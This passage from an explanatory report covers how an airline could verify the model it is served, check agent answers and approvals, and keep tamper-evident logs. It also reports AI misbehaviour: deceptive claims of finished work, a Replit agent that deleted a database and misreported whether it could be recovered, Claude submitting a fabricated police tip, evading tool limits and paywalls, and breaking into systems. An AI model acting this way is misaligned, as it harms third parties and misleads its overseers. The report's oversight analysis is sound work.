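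For an airline in the EU, the chatbot notice is simple, and Anthropic's usage policy already requires one. A private reply about a refund probably doesn't need its own label, because it isn't text published on a matter of public interest. The machine-readable mark is harder because the airline may count as the provider of the agent, which it built and runs under its own name, but can't easily watermark the output of a model it doesn't control. It should ask the model's provider what marking the output already has.

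California's AI Transparency Act does less for the airline because, as the National Law Review notes, its disclosure duties don't extend to text. The act covers companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in the state. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), since August 2 these companies have had to do three things:

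- put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that their systems generate
- let users add a visible one
- offer a free public tool that detects the company's own content

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* was originally due to take effect on January 1, but an amendment, AB 853, moved the date. A violation can carry a $5,000 penalty, and each day it continues counts as a separate violation.

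Further duties begin on January 1, 2027. Large online platforms will have to check uploaded content for provenance data, and may not knowingly strip records that follow recognised standards where keeping them is technically feasible. This addresses the most common way honest users lose their credentials. Mondaq's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* reports that sites offering models for download may not knowingly make available a system that omits the required disclosures. A user with the weights could still disable the marking afterwards.

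### Which model answered?

Marks and labels identify AI content, but the airline can't use them to check whether it is getting the model it pays for. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a host can save money unnoticed. The host can switch to a cheaper model, store the weights at lower precision (quantisation), drop part of a long conversation, or reduce the amount of hidden reasoning.

According to Zhou and colleagues, a mid-2024 audit of nine commercial hosts found that 11 of 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models had output distributions that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. The audit couldn't establish why, since a misconfigured server would look much like deliberate cost-cutting.

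#### The signatures on reasoning blocks

Claude's interface returns a field named `signature` with each block of reasoning, so a developer at the airline might think that the provider already supplies proof. Anthropic describes the field as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software sends back unchanged in the next request. AWS's *Thinking encryption* adds that the field is used to verify that Claude generated the returned block. For some accounts, Anthropic also rejects a request if the customer has changed the instructions, tools or messages that came before the block.

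Similarly, Google's *Thought signatures* tells developers using Gemini to return these encrypted fields exactly as received, and Gemini 3 models reject a tool-calling request that lacks a required one. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* gives a practical reason: the model performs better at tool calls when it keeps its earlier reasoning.

In both cases, the check assures the provider that the reasoning is genuine. Without it, a customer could plant false reasoning in the conversation and have the model continue from it. Only the provider holds the key, so outsiders can't run the check, whereas anyone can check an ordinary digital signature with a public key. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, describes opening a session log to inspect Claude's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature with no text. The interface normally shows users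 only a summary of the reasoning. If the airline gave such a block to a court, the court would have to ask Anthropic what it contained and whether it was genuine.

A provider could instead sign each complete response, together with the model's name, so that anyone could check it. Signing would add little overhead and would expose a reseller that substituted another model, a risk that Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also mentions. But it wouldn't help against a dishonest provider because, as Song points out, the signed receipt would come from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

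#### Hardware attestation

An attestation is a signed statement, often backed by hardware, about which software ran and in what state. The manufacturer puts a private key in the chip. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes each layer of software before running it. The customer sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hashes, which prevents the host from replaying an old statement. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of software it trusts. To identify the model, the attested software must also hash the weights it loads. The customer's connection must also end inside the attested machine.

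Attestation adds fairly little overhead. Song cites measurements on NVIDIA's H100 in which protected mode reduced throughput by 2.9% when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one. Zhou and colleagues report an overhead below 7% for most queries, and close to zero for larger models and longer texts.

The customer has to trust the chip maker, its keys and its firmware. NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what its protection covers, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review by the IT consultancy noze. This exclusion matters more here than in most uses of the technology because a dishonest host has physical access to the machine.

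Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests from its devices, and publishes the software images. Google's Private AI Compute also attests its machines, but according to a rule quoted by noze, Google compares the results with internal reference values, so Google does the checking rather than the user. In 2025, Anthropic published an early sketch of such a system, in which a server releases decryption keys only to machines whose software matches. Smaller hosts already sell attested access to open models. For example, Phala's product page for Google's Gemma 4 31B, *Google* (2026), lists a signed receipt among the evidence that customers can check. For the most capable closed models, there is no clear evidence of an equivalent that ordinary customers can verify themselves. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to govern deployed models and likewise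 finds that the readiness of most of them depends on a cooperative deployer.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer was computed with particular weights, without revealing the weights or relying on a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights. For each request, it returns the answer and a proof, which the customer's computer checks against the commitment.

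Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how the proof works. The provider writes the model's calculation as a huge set of equations over whole numbers modulo a prime. Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a sum of products. A protocol called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds with random challenges, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A provider that lies about the total will almost certainly fail a challenge. For functions that are hard to write as equations, the provider proves that every input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

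Many systems can check a proof in seconds or less, but producing one is slow. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. This proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs 6.4 cents per request at public GPU prices.

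If the airline's agent handled 200,000 conversations a month and each took four requests of that size, proving every output would cost about $51,000 a month. Proving a random 1% would cost about $500 and would almost certainly expose a host that substituted another model in one of every 1,000 requests. The host would have to commit to every answer before learning which ones the airline had chosen, because otherwise it could cheat on the rest.

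Anthropic released the code of its own prototype, FlashProve, in November. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. In Solberg's comparison, FlashProve proves inference for a 400-billion-parameter Llama model that uses about 16 billion parameters per token. It hides the weights, while Sable's proofs would gradually leak them. But a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default, and FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, so a host could cut a reply short and still produce a valid proof. Sable covers the whole reply, including where the model stops. Anthropic has published FlashProve as research, and there is no sign yet of a version for Claude customers.

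##### The model that the proof describes

Hosted models normally calculate with floating-point numbers, and the rounding varies with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. Proofs need exact arithmetic, so Sable and FlashProve define an integer version of the model, and the host must serve that version. Sable's version of one Qwen model had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Its versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. An airline would probably accept that difference, but it should test the version it will receive.

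Song avoids the substitute by checking random parts of the normal floating-point calculation, within a tolerance for rounding. In a test with a very small model, the verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected 13 kinds of cheating, including skipped layers and an altered hidden prompt. But by default, a host could skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work, and they already take around 100 times as long as the answer.

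Even an exact proof doesn't establish that a model is large or good. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that when the weights are secret, a provider can choose them so that a nominally large network computes only what a small one would. The proof is still valid, because the answer does follow from the committed weights. This is less of a problem for the airline, because it can test the committed model on its own refund cases before signing a contract. The proofs then show that the same weights answered its passengers.

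#### Running a sample again

A customer that has the weights can rerun some requests and compare the outputs. Even an honest host's outputs often fail to match exactly because of rounding, so *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the host store a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations that tolerates small numerical differences. The checker runs the prompt and reply through its own copy of the model in a single pass and compares the result with the fingerprint. A changed model, prompt or precision produces a different fingerprint.

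According to Song, the fingerprints take up only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 33 kilobytes for a 4,096-token request. Another method of this type distinguished 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly. The main cost is hardware that can run the model, though it only has to process the sample.

The airline would have to trust little beyond its own copy and setup. But this works only for models with downloadable weights, or for an auditor who has been given access by the provider. Song also notes that the checker needs the full prompt, including any hidden instructions, and some methods need the random seed. If no single party can be trusted to judge, several hosts can run the same request and let a referee settle any disagreement, which requires only one host to be honest. In one such system, making the calculations reproducible slowed a GPU by 58% to 98%.

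#### Statistical tests

The airline can test an interface without anyone's cooperation by sending it many prompts and comparing its answers with a known reference's. One such test needs about ten samples per prompt and detected a range of changes with a median success rate of 77.4%. Zhou and colleagues call it the only defence of this type that a customer can run alone.

Partial substitution is harder to detect. Suppose a gateway sends a share *ε* of requests to a cheaper model, and a test question exposes the cheaper model with probability *q*. To keep the chance of missing it below *δ*, the customer needs about

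*m* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*εq*)

questions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applies this formula to a small model whose host replaces 16-bit weights with 4-bit ones. With an open-ended question, *q* was 0.42, so catching a 10% substitution took about 72 queries at *δ* = 0.05. With a question that had few plausible answers, *q* fell to 0.06, barely above the test's 5% false-alarm rate, and the test was useless. At a substitution rate of 1%, even the good question would need more than 700 queries.

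Other evidence is less encouraging. Song reports that tests of whole output distributions fail when a host substitutes another model on 20% of requests or fewer, and *Broken on Arrival* (2026) cites a finding that output-based checks are unreliable against quantised or partial substitution. The better result came from a controlled mixture and a carefully chosen question, so the airline shouldn't expect the same from arbitrary prompts.

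A host might also recognise test questions and send only those to the real model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses an ordinary question and looks at the distribution of one-token answers. These queries should be harder to tell apart from normal traffic.

Every comparison depends on its reference answers. *KBF* (2026), which tested an auditing method on 16 commercial endpoints, collected its reference answers from one fixed provider for each model, with automatic rerouting switched off. An airline that suspects its reseller could do something similar by buying a few hundred answers directly from the developer. If it already buys directly and the model is closed, it can only compare new answers with those it collected earlier. This can reveal a change but not whether the service was genuine originally, and a legitimate update may look the same as a cheaper substitute. Developers sometimes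 help verify their open models. *Broken on Arrival* mentions Kimi Vendor Verifier, which checks other companies' deployments of the Kimi family.

| Method | What it shows | Whom the customer must trust | Recent measured cost | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Which software, and potentially which weights, a machine loaded | Chip maker; whoever has physical access | 2.9% to 15.4% less throughput | Apple, for its own service; some smaller hosts |
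| Zero-knowledge proof | The answer follows from committed weights | The cryptography and the checking software | 41 to 50 times inference for Sable; 70 to 95 for FlashProve | Research code, including Anthropic's |
| Running a sample again | The host's calculation closely matches a known copy | The checker's copy and setup | One pass per sampled request, plus about 33 kB for 4,096 tokens | Anyone with the weights |
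| Statistical test | The answers resemble a reference | The source of the reference | About 72 queries in one favourable case | Any customer can run one |

An airline using a closed model can run statistical tests now, preferably at irregular times and from an account that doesn't look like an auditor's. It could also ask for signed responses in its next contract, which would at least show whether a reseller had changed anything. If it rents an open model from a host it doesn't know well, re-running a small random sample is better because it gives much stronger evidence than a statistical test and takes far less computation than a proof.

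## Verifying what an agent did and whether it was allowed

Proof that the contracted model wrote a refund message does not establish that $180 is the right amount or that anyone allowed the payment. The airline needs separate evidence for each, and a record that will still convince an outsider when a passenger or her bank disputes the refund months later.

### Checking that an answer is right

Checks of correctness differ greatly in strength, and the task usually determines which ones are possible.

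| Check, weakest first | What it establishes | Where it works | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid format | The amount is a number and the booking reference has the right length | Any structured output | The amount and the booking |
| Citation | A named source supports the statement | Answers drawn from documents | The source may be out of date or irrelevant |
| Recomputation | The same inputs give the same answer | Sums, dates, database queries | The inputs or the formula |
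| Tests | A program behaves correctly in the cases tried | Software | Every case that nobody tried |
| Machine-checked proof | A stated property holds for every input | Mathematics, small critical programs | The property may not be what people wanted |

The order isn't strict. Recomputing one refund is a better check on that refund than any set of tests, but tests rank higher here because they apply to a program that will handle thousands of refunds.

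The airline can recompute the $180 refund. Its code subtracts any cancellation fee and earlier refunds from the fare paid, then compares the result with the amount in the agent's tool call. This takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to rely on the model's arithmetic. The airline can't recompute a reply about whether a passenger may bring a cello on board, and usually the best it can do is cite the baggage rules.

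#### How often citations fail

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, doesn't support the statement, or is itself wrong. Software can catch the first problem by opening the link. If the agent quotes the source, software can also check that the words appear there, but deciding whether they support the statement takes judgement.

AI models have often made statements that their cited sources don't support. Wu and colleagues (2025, *Nature Communications*) checked models' medical answers against the cited sources and found no support for about 30% of the individual statements made by GPT-4o with web search. Also in 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries assess roughly 3,000 answers about the news from four AI assistants, and they found serious sourcing problems in 31%. The airline should measure how often its own support agent makes unsupported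 statements before it treats a citation as evidence, even though today's models are better and searching a few hundred pages of the airline's own rules is easier than searching the web.

#### An agent's own report of success

An agent can say "I have refunded $180" whether or not the payment went through. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that 2.1% of the model's reasoning responses in representative ChatGPT traffic were deceptive, compared with 4.8% for its predecessor, o3. Deceptive responses include claims to have done work the model hadn't done. At the 2.1% rate, an agent that gave one reasoning response per conversation would mislead about 4,200 passengers in 200,000 conversations. A refund agent might do much better because its tools return clear results, but that shouldn't be assumed.

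Agents also make false reports about their own mistakes. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, then told him he couldn't restore it, although he later did.

Tests are better evidence than an agent's report, but they also overstate success. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked software maintainers to review AI-written code changes that had passed the automated tests of a well-known benchmark. It reported in March 2026 that the maintainers would have rejected about half. Some rejections were for style and code quality, so the share of changes that didn't work was lower.

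*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes separate "guardian agents" that watch the main agent, so that oversight doesn't depend on what the main agent reports about itself. For a refund, the airline already has a simpler option, its rule against sending a confirmation until the payment system reports success.

#### What a proof covers

A proof checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the last. Anyone can rerun the checker, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the proof. The developers of Cedar, the language used for the airline's refund rules, used the proof checker Lean to prove that a matching forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. The proof is about a mathematical model of Cedar's engine, which they compare with the production code on large numbers of random requests.

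The airline can therefore be very confident that its engine won't allow a cancellation that the flown-leg rule forbids. The proof doesn't show that $50 is a sensible limit, or that the flight system reported the right number of flown legs. Nobody can prove that a reply was polite until someone defines politeness precisely, and a precise definition probably wouldn't match what people mean by the word.

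### Who gave permission

An agent can calculate a refund correctly and still break the airline's rules by issuing it. If the only evidence of approval is a line in the agent's conversation that reads "supervisor approved", the agent could have made it up or a passenger could have typed it.

Stronger evidence is a signed permission, often called a mandate. The person who grants it signs a short record with a private key, and whoever carries out the action checks the signature. For the $180 refund, a member of staff might sign this:

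`{"agent": "support-agent-3", "action": "refund", "booking": "K7Q2M", "max_usd": 180, "expires": "2026-12-04T15:00Z", "uses": 1}`

Before it pays, the payment system checks that the signature belongs to someone allowed to approve refunds, that the agent named in the mandate is the one making the request, and that the booking, amount and time match the mandate's terms. The agent proves its identity with its own key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without that key. Without the limit on uses, the agent could present the same valid approval twice and pay out $360. To enforce that limit, the payment system has to record which approvals it has already accepted, because the signature doesn't change after the first payment.

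An agent may need to pass part of its authority to another agent. The safe rule is that each step can only narrow it. If *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ are the sets of actions allowed at each step, *L*₁, …, *L*ₙ the spending limits and *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ the expiry times, then the last agent may do only what is in

*A*₁ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ,

up to min(*L*₁, …, *L*ₙ) and before min(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ). The recipient needs the whole chain of signatures to check this. It also needs a way to learn that someone has withdrawn a permission, which is one reason to keep expiry times short.

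#### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let agents buy things on people's behalf. Card payment systems are normally designed for a person clicking "buy". When an agent does it, the merchant and the bank need to know whether the customer asked for the purchase. The version Google announced addresses this with three signed records.

If the customer is present, the main record is the Cart Mandate. Suppose a passenger's personal assistant finds a ticket for $372. The airline commits to the offer by signing the contents of the cart, including the price and refund terms. The passenger's device shows her the cart, and she signs it with a key stored on the device. The airline can't raise the price afterwards without invalidating the signatures, and the passenger can't plausibly say she agreed to a different fare.

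The Intent Mandate is for purchases made while she is away. She might sign an instruction to buy one return ticket to Lisbon for at most $400 by Friday evening. When the assistant finds the $372 ticket on Thursday, the airline can check that the purchase matches her instruction and can still require her to confirm the final cart. The card network and the bank receive a third record, the Payment Mandate, which shows that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present, so they can judge the risk of fraud.

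Exact limits are much easier to enforce than purposes. Software can compare $372 with $400, but people could disagree about whether a flight with two overnight stops is the ticket she wanted. A planted instruction on a travel site could also steer the assistant to a poor ticket at $399, and every signature would still be valid. The mandate limits her loss to $400 but doesn't ensure that she gets a good ticket.

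The assistant can also spend more in total than it was allowed to by showing the same Intent Mandate to two airlines at once. Each airline sees a valid permission for a $400 ticket, so only a party that sees both purchases, such as the bank, can stop the second one. The solution is a running total kept outside the agent, as with the airline's six refunds of $45.

#### How a website can recognise an agent

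A passenger's assistant may also visit the airline's website without buying anything. Most websites identify automated visitors by their network address or by a line of text identifying the software. But addresses change, and anyone can copy the text.

Web Bot Auth, a scheme under development at the internet's main standards body, uses signatures instead:

1. The company that runs the agent publishes its public keys at a fixed web address.
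2. The agent adds a signature to each request, with the time it was made, an expiry time and the address of the keys.
3. The website, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the key and checks the signature.

A valid signature shows which company's agent is visiting, but not whom the agent is acting for or what that person allowed. In the scheme's basic version, the signature may cover little more than the site's name and timestamps, so it doesn't protect the contents of a form the agent submits. An airline that wants to let a passenger's assistant change her booking would also need a mandate.

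The airline can also refuse an agent that the passenger has authorised. In March 2026, a federal judge in California found that Amazon was likely to show that Perplexity's shopping agent had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court soon put her order on hold. Whatever the courts decide, a website can apply its own rules much more easily if agents identify themselves.

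#### Adoption in 2026

AP2 launched with the support of more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. In January 2026, Google announced the Universal Commerce Protocol, a broader shopping standard it developed with Shopify, Walmart, Target and others. The protocol is compatible with AP2. OpenAI and Stripe have a competing standard for purchases in ChatGPT, so a merchant may have to support both.

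Adoption of signed requests is further along. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests since 2025, and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of websites, checks such signatures. Visa has built a protocol for shopping agents on the same method. But a company's support for a standard doesn't show that its customers use it, and there is no clear evidence of how many payments carry a mandate. For now, the airline should expect many agents to send unsigned requests and log in with a passenger's own password.

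### What a useful record contains

An action record should let someone who wasn't there work out what happened and whether the rules allowed it. It has to include what the tools returned, because rerunning the agent may not reproduce the same steps. Xu attributes this difficulty to random sampling and changes in the tools, and recommends logging complete sequences of prompts, tool calls, tool outputs and outcomes.

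Khan and colleagues propose linking these into a graph that includes the agent's plans and intermediate reasoning, so that an auditor can follow the work from the original request to the result. Their framework would also log the version of each policy and every human decision to approve, change or refuse an action. They give a plan for testing it but no results. The reasoning is the least reliable part of the graph, because an agent's explanation of a step may not be the real reason for it. An auditor should give more weight to the tool calls and results.

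For the $180 refund, the airline's gateway might write this:

```
{
  "number": 48213,
  "time": "2026-12-04T14:32:08Z",
  "agent": "support-agent-3",
  "model": "name and version reported by the host",
  "on_behalf_of": "passenger 7f2a, signed-in session 81c",
  "request": "hash of the passenger's message",
  "action": {"id": "call_07", "name": "refund",
             "booking": "K7Q2M", "amount_usd": 180},
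  "facts": {"fare_usd": 180, "flown_legs": 0,
            "already_refunded_usd": 0},
  "policy": "refund rules, version 12",
  "decisions": ["14:21 denied: no approval",
                "14:32 allowed: approval attached"],
  "approval": "signed mandate from staff member 114",
  "result": "paid, processor reference 90-5521",
  "reply": "hash of the message sent to the passenger",
  "previous_hash": "hash of record 48212",
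  "signature": "made with the gateway's key"
}
```

The "facts" field is easy to forget, but it lets the airline show what information its software had when it paid, even if the fare rules or flight data change later. The policy version lets the airline show which policy was in force at the time, provided it keeps the old versions.

| Dispute | What the record settles |
|---|---|
| The passenger says the agent promised $780 | The hash shows whether the airline's copy of the message is the one it logged |
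| She says the money never arrived | The airline's system received a success report; the processor's own records have to show the rest |
| The airline says nobody approved the payment | A valid mandate shows that someone used staff member 114's key |
| An auditor says $180 was the wrong amount | The auditor can recompute it from the stored facts and rules |
| She says she never asked for a cancellation | The request came from her signed-in session, but someone else may have been using her phone |
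| The approver says she was never shown the earlier refunds | Nothing, unless the airline also logs what was on her screen |

The last dispute could well arise, because people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) also reports. An airline could log how long each approver had the case open. Khan and colleagues suggest tracking how often people override the agent, and an employee who approves 400 refunds in a row deserves a closer look.

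#### Chained hashes

A signature on each record stops outsiders from altering it, but the airline holds the signing key and could write a new version. Chaining the records makes this harder. Let *r*ᵢ be record number *i* without its own hash, and *H* a hash function. Each record's hash also covers the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ),

where ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. If someone changes the amount in record 48213, its hash changes, so it no longer matches the value stored in record 48214. Repairing that record changes its hash too, and so on to the end of the log.

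The airline could still alter a record and recompute the whole chain, since hashing a million records takes seconds. It therefore has to give the latest hash to someone it doesn't control. It might send one to an auditor every hour, or include one in each passenger's receipt. After that, changing any earlier record would produce a chain that doesn't match the shared hash. The airline can still alter records written since it last shared a hash, so sharing hashes more often leaves fewer records open to change.

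An auditor can check that one refund is in the log without reading all of it if the airline arranges its hashes in a tree, in which each hash covers the two below it. For a log of *n* records, the proof needs only about log₂ *n* hashes. For a million records, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Browsers rely on public logs of this kind to detect website certificates that an authority issued wrongly.

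#### Events that never reached the log

Chaining protects only what someone logged. If the agent paid $180 through a second, unlogged route to the payment system, the log would still contain records 48212 and 48213 with no gap between them, and the hashes would match. Khan and colleagues reasonably describe such records as an immutable audit trail, but the trail can still be incomplete.

The airline can reduce the risk by having the gateway write one entry before it sends a payment request and another when the result comes back. If the software crashes in between, the unmatched entry identifies the request to check. The payment system should also refuse any request without a receipt from the log.

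The most useful check compares the log with a record that someone else keeps. If the payment processor's statement shows 612 refunds for the day and the log shows 611, one refund is missing from the log. This works for payments because banks count them for their own purposes, but nobody keeps a similar count of what an agent types into web forms.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) covers unintended actions its models took on other people's websites. It describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool.

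Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a Philadelphia police form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

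The instructions told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't mention forms. A list of prohibitions is weak because it allows anything its writers forgot. Cedar denies actions by default, and a rule that blocked all submissions except on approved sites would have stopped the tip even if nobody had anticipated that Claude might contact the police.

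#### What the records held

The model submitted the tip at 11:27 p.m. on July 18. Anthropic found it on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7, according to the police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). A note in Anthropic's report says it told the police on October 8. The tip had gone to spam, and no investigator received it. The police didn't explain why it went to spam, so it may have been luck that it didn't reach an investigator.

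Anthropic and the police both had records of the tip throughout. Anthropic had saved enough of the run to quote the tip and describe the empty fields. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the submission in the website's tip records after Anthropic told them about it. Chained hashes would not have helped, because nobody had altered or deleted anything. The police had no sign that the tip came from software, which a signed request could have given them, and Anthropic was not running a search for this kind of action.

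#### Why the search took so long

Anthropic had been searching its transcripts since July for a more serious problem, Claude models breaking into real companies' systems. This had happened in several cybersecurity tests after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company looked for more cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent, and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR.

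The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

A false tip is less severe than a break-in, so a search for break-ins could have missed it even if the search included the right transcript. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Anthropic looked for less serious actions only after it had finished looking for incidents as bad as the earlier ones. That order was reasonable, but a list of every form a model submitted to a live website would probably have revealed the tip much sooner, and software could have made that list without judging severity.

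Some of the other cases would have been harder to spot in a log. Bot Mutiny describes one in which Claude Mythos 5, while helping a researcher with statistics, copied a token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to run database queries that the agency normally charges for. The server accepted the token with each request, so a reviewer would have had to know that the agency meant it only for the dashboard to see the problem.

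#### What changed

Some changes came before the tip was discovered. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, describes a classifier that checks for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not have caught the tip, since a model working on randomly chosen web pages is supposed to be online.

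After the tip, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also moved some public tests offline, began moving internal agents to centrally managed systems, and said it was changing its training. In Anthropic's tests, its new blocking tool stopped every case in the report. This is weak evidence that the tool will stop future cases, because Anthropic already knew what the reported cases looked like. A better test would use actions that the tool's designers hadn't seen.

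Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Rijo points out that the report omits how many incidents the company found, how many transcripts it reviewed and how often the behaviour occurred. The review was also unfinished, so the published cases are a minimum. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that studies AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification. He has a point, since the police learned from Anthropic that its model had put a record on their website.

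### Objections to keeping records

#### Privacy

A complete record of an agent's actions also contains information about its users. The refund entry shows who was travelling and when she changed her plans, and the full conversation might show that she cancelled because of an illness. Ansari observes that monitoring each request affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring how companies train models, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

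The airline can keep personal details out of the permanent log by storing only their hashes there. A plain hash isn't enough, because a five-character booking reference has about 60 million possible values, and an ordinary computer could hash them all in under a minute. The airline should add a long random number to each item before hashing it, and keep that number with the original text in a separate database. If it later has to delete a passenger's data, it can erase the text and the random number, and the chain can still be verified. The booking reference in the refund record shown earlier would need this treatment too.

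After deletion, the airline can no longer use the record to settle a dispute about that booking, so it could reasonably keep the details until the deadline for payment disputes and legal claims has passed, then erase them.

#### Cost

Storing the records is cheap. If the airline's agent handles 200,000 conversations a month with five tool calls each, it produces a million records. At two kilobytes per record, that is two gigabytes, which costs a few cents a month to store on a commercial cloud. Hashes and signatures add very little to that cost.

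Most of the effort goes into connecting systems that the airline bought at different times from different suppliers. The gateway has to get the flown legs from one system, the fare from another and the approval from a third, and store them with the payment. An airline that already does this for its policy engine can reuse most of the work. A small company with no policy engine might start with payments and cancellations, and log simple look-ups in less detail.

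#### Records nobody reads

Anthropic's case supports the most serious objection, which is that a log does nothing until someone looks at it. Reading a sample doesn't help much with rare errors. Suppose the agent pays 20,000 refunds a month and one in 1,000 is wrong. The chance that a reviewer who reads *n* random records sees at least one wrong refund is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

For 200 records, this is about 18%. To reach 95%, she would need to read about 3,000, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each.

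Every night, software can check all 20,000 for problems the airline can define exactly, such as a payment that appears in the processor's statement but not in the log, a total above $50 with no valid approval, or a confirmation sent before the payment succeeded. Reviewers can then focus on the cases it flags, plus a small random sample to look for problems nobody has defined yet. The airline should also occasionally plant a few false records without telling the reviewers, and measure how long they take to find them.

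## Where the provider no longer controls the model

Anthropic found the false police tip because it had kept transcripts of its own tests. A developer that publishes a model's weights gets no transcripts from the people who download them, and it can't block a reply or ban an account, because the model runs on someone else's machines. It can only attach a licence, train the model carefully before release, and hope that the companies that store and host copies will help.

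A provider can also lose much of its control over a hosted model when users hide behind a reseller, or when the company that runs the controls wants to evade them.

### What the licences restrict

Amazon released Ergo, a model for coding and agents, on December 1. Anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), companies may use Ergo commercially, retrain it and sell altered versions if they include the licence with every copy. The licence's acceptable use policy bans fraud, attacking other people's systems and deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards. It requires human oversight, testing and notices to end users when Ergo is used for decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law. Amazon also states that it did not design or test Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk,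 such as screening job applicants.

A company that sells access to Ergo needs a separate agreement with Amazon if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months, including revenue unrelated to Ergo. An airline that only uses Ergo in its own support chat would easily exceed that figure, but the condition doesn't apply because it isn't selling access to Ergo.

Other recent licences have similar conditions on hosting. The standard MIT software licence places no limits on what people do with the software, but KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes an adapted version that is free until a company sells model hosting. The Chinese company Moonshot also started from MIT-style terms for Kimi K3, released in July, and added a $20 million threshold. 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) points out that a start-up earning $19 million a year entirely from selling model access would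 not need an agreement, but a large cloud company would need one as soon as it began to sell access to K3.

| Model | Licence | Restrictions on use | Condition on selling access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon's own | Yes, in an acceptable use policy | Separate agreement above $20 million in total revenue |
| Mistral Large 4 | Adapted MIT | The reported condition is commercial | Applies to companies that sell model hosting |
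| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own, with MIT-style terms | The reported conditions are commercial | Separate agreement above $20 million in total revenue |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | None | None |

Of these licences, only Ergo's clearly restricts what people may do with the model. The reported conditions for Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 protect the developers' income from hosting. They are also easier to enforce than restrictions on use, because a company that sells access to a model has to advertise it, whereas a fraudster can use the same model in private.

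### Responsible AI Licences

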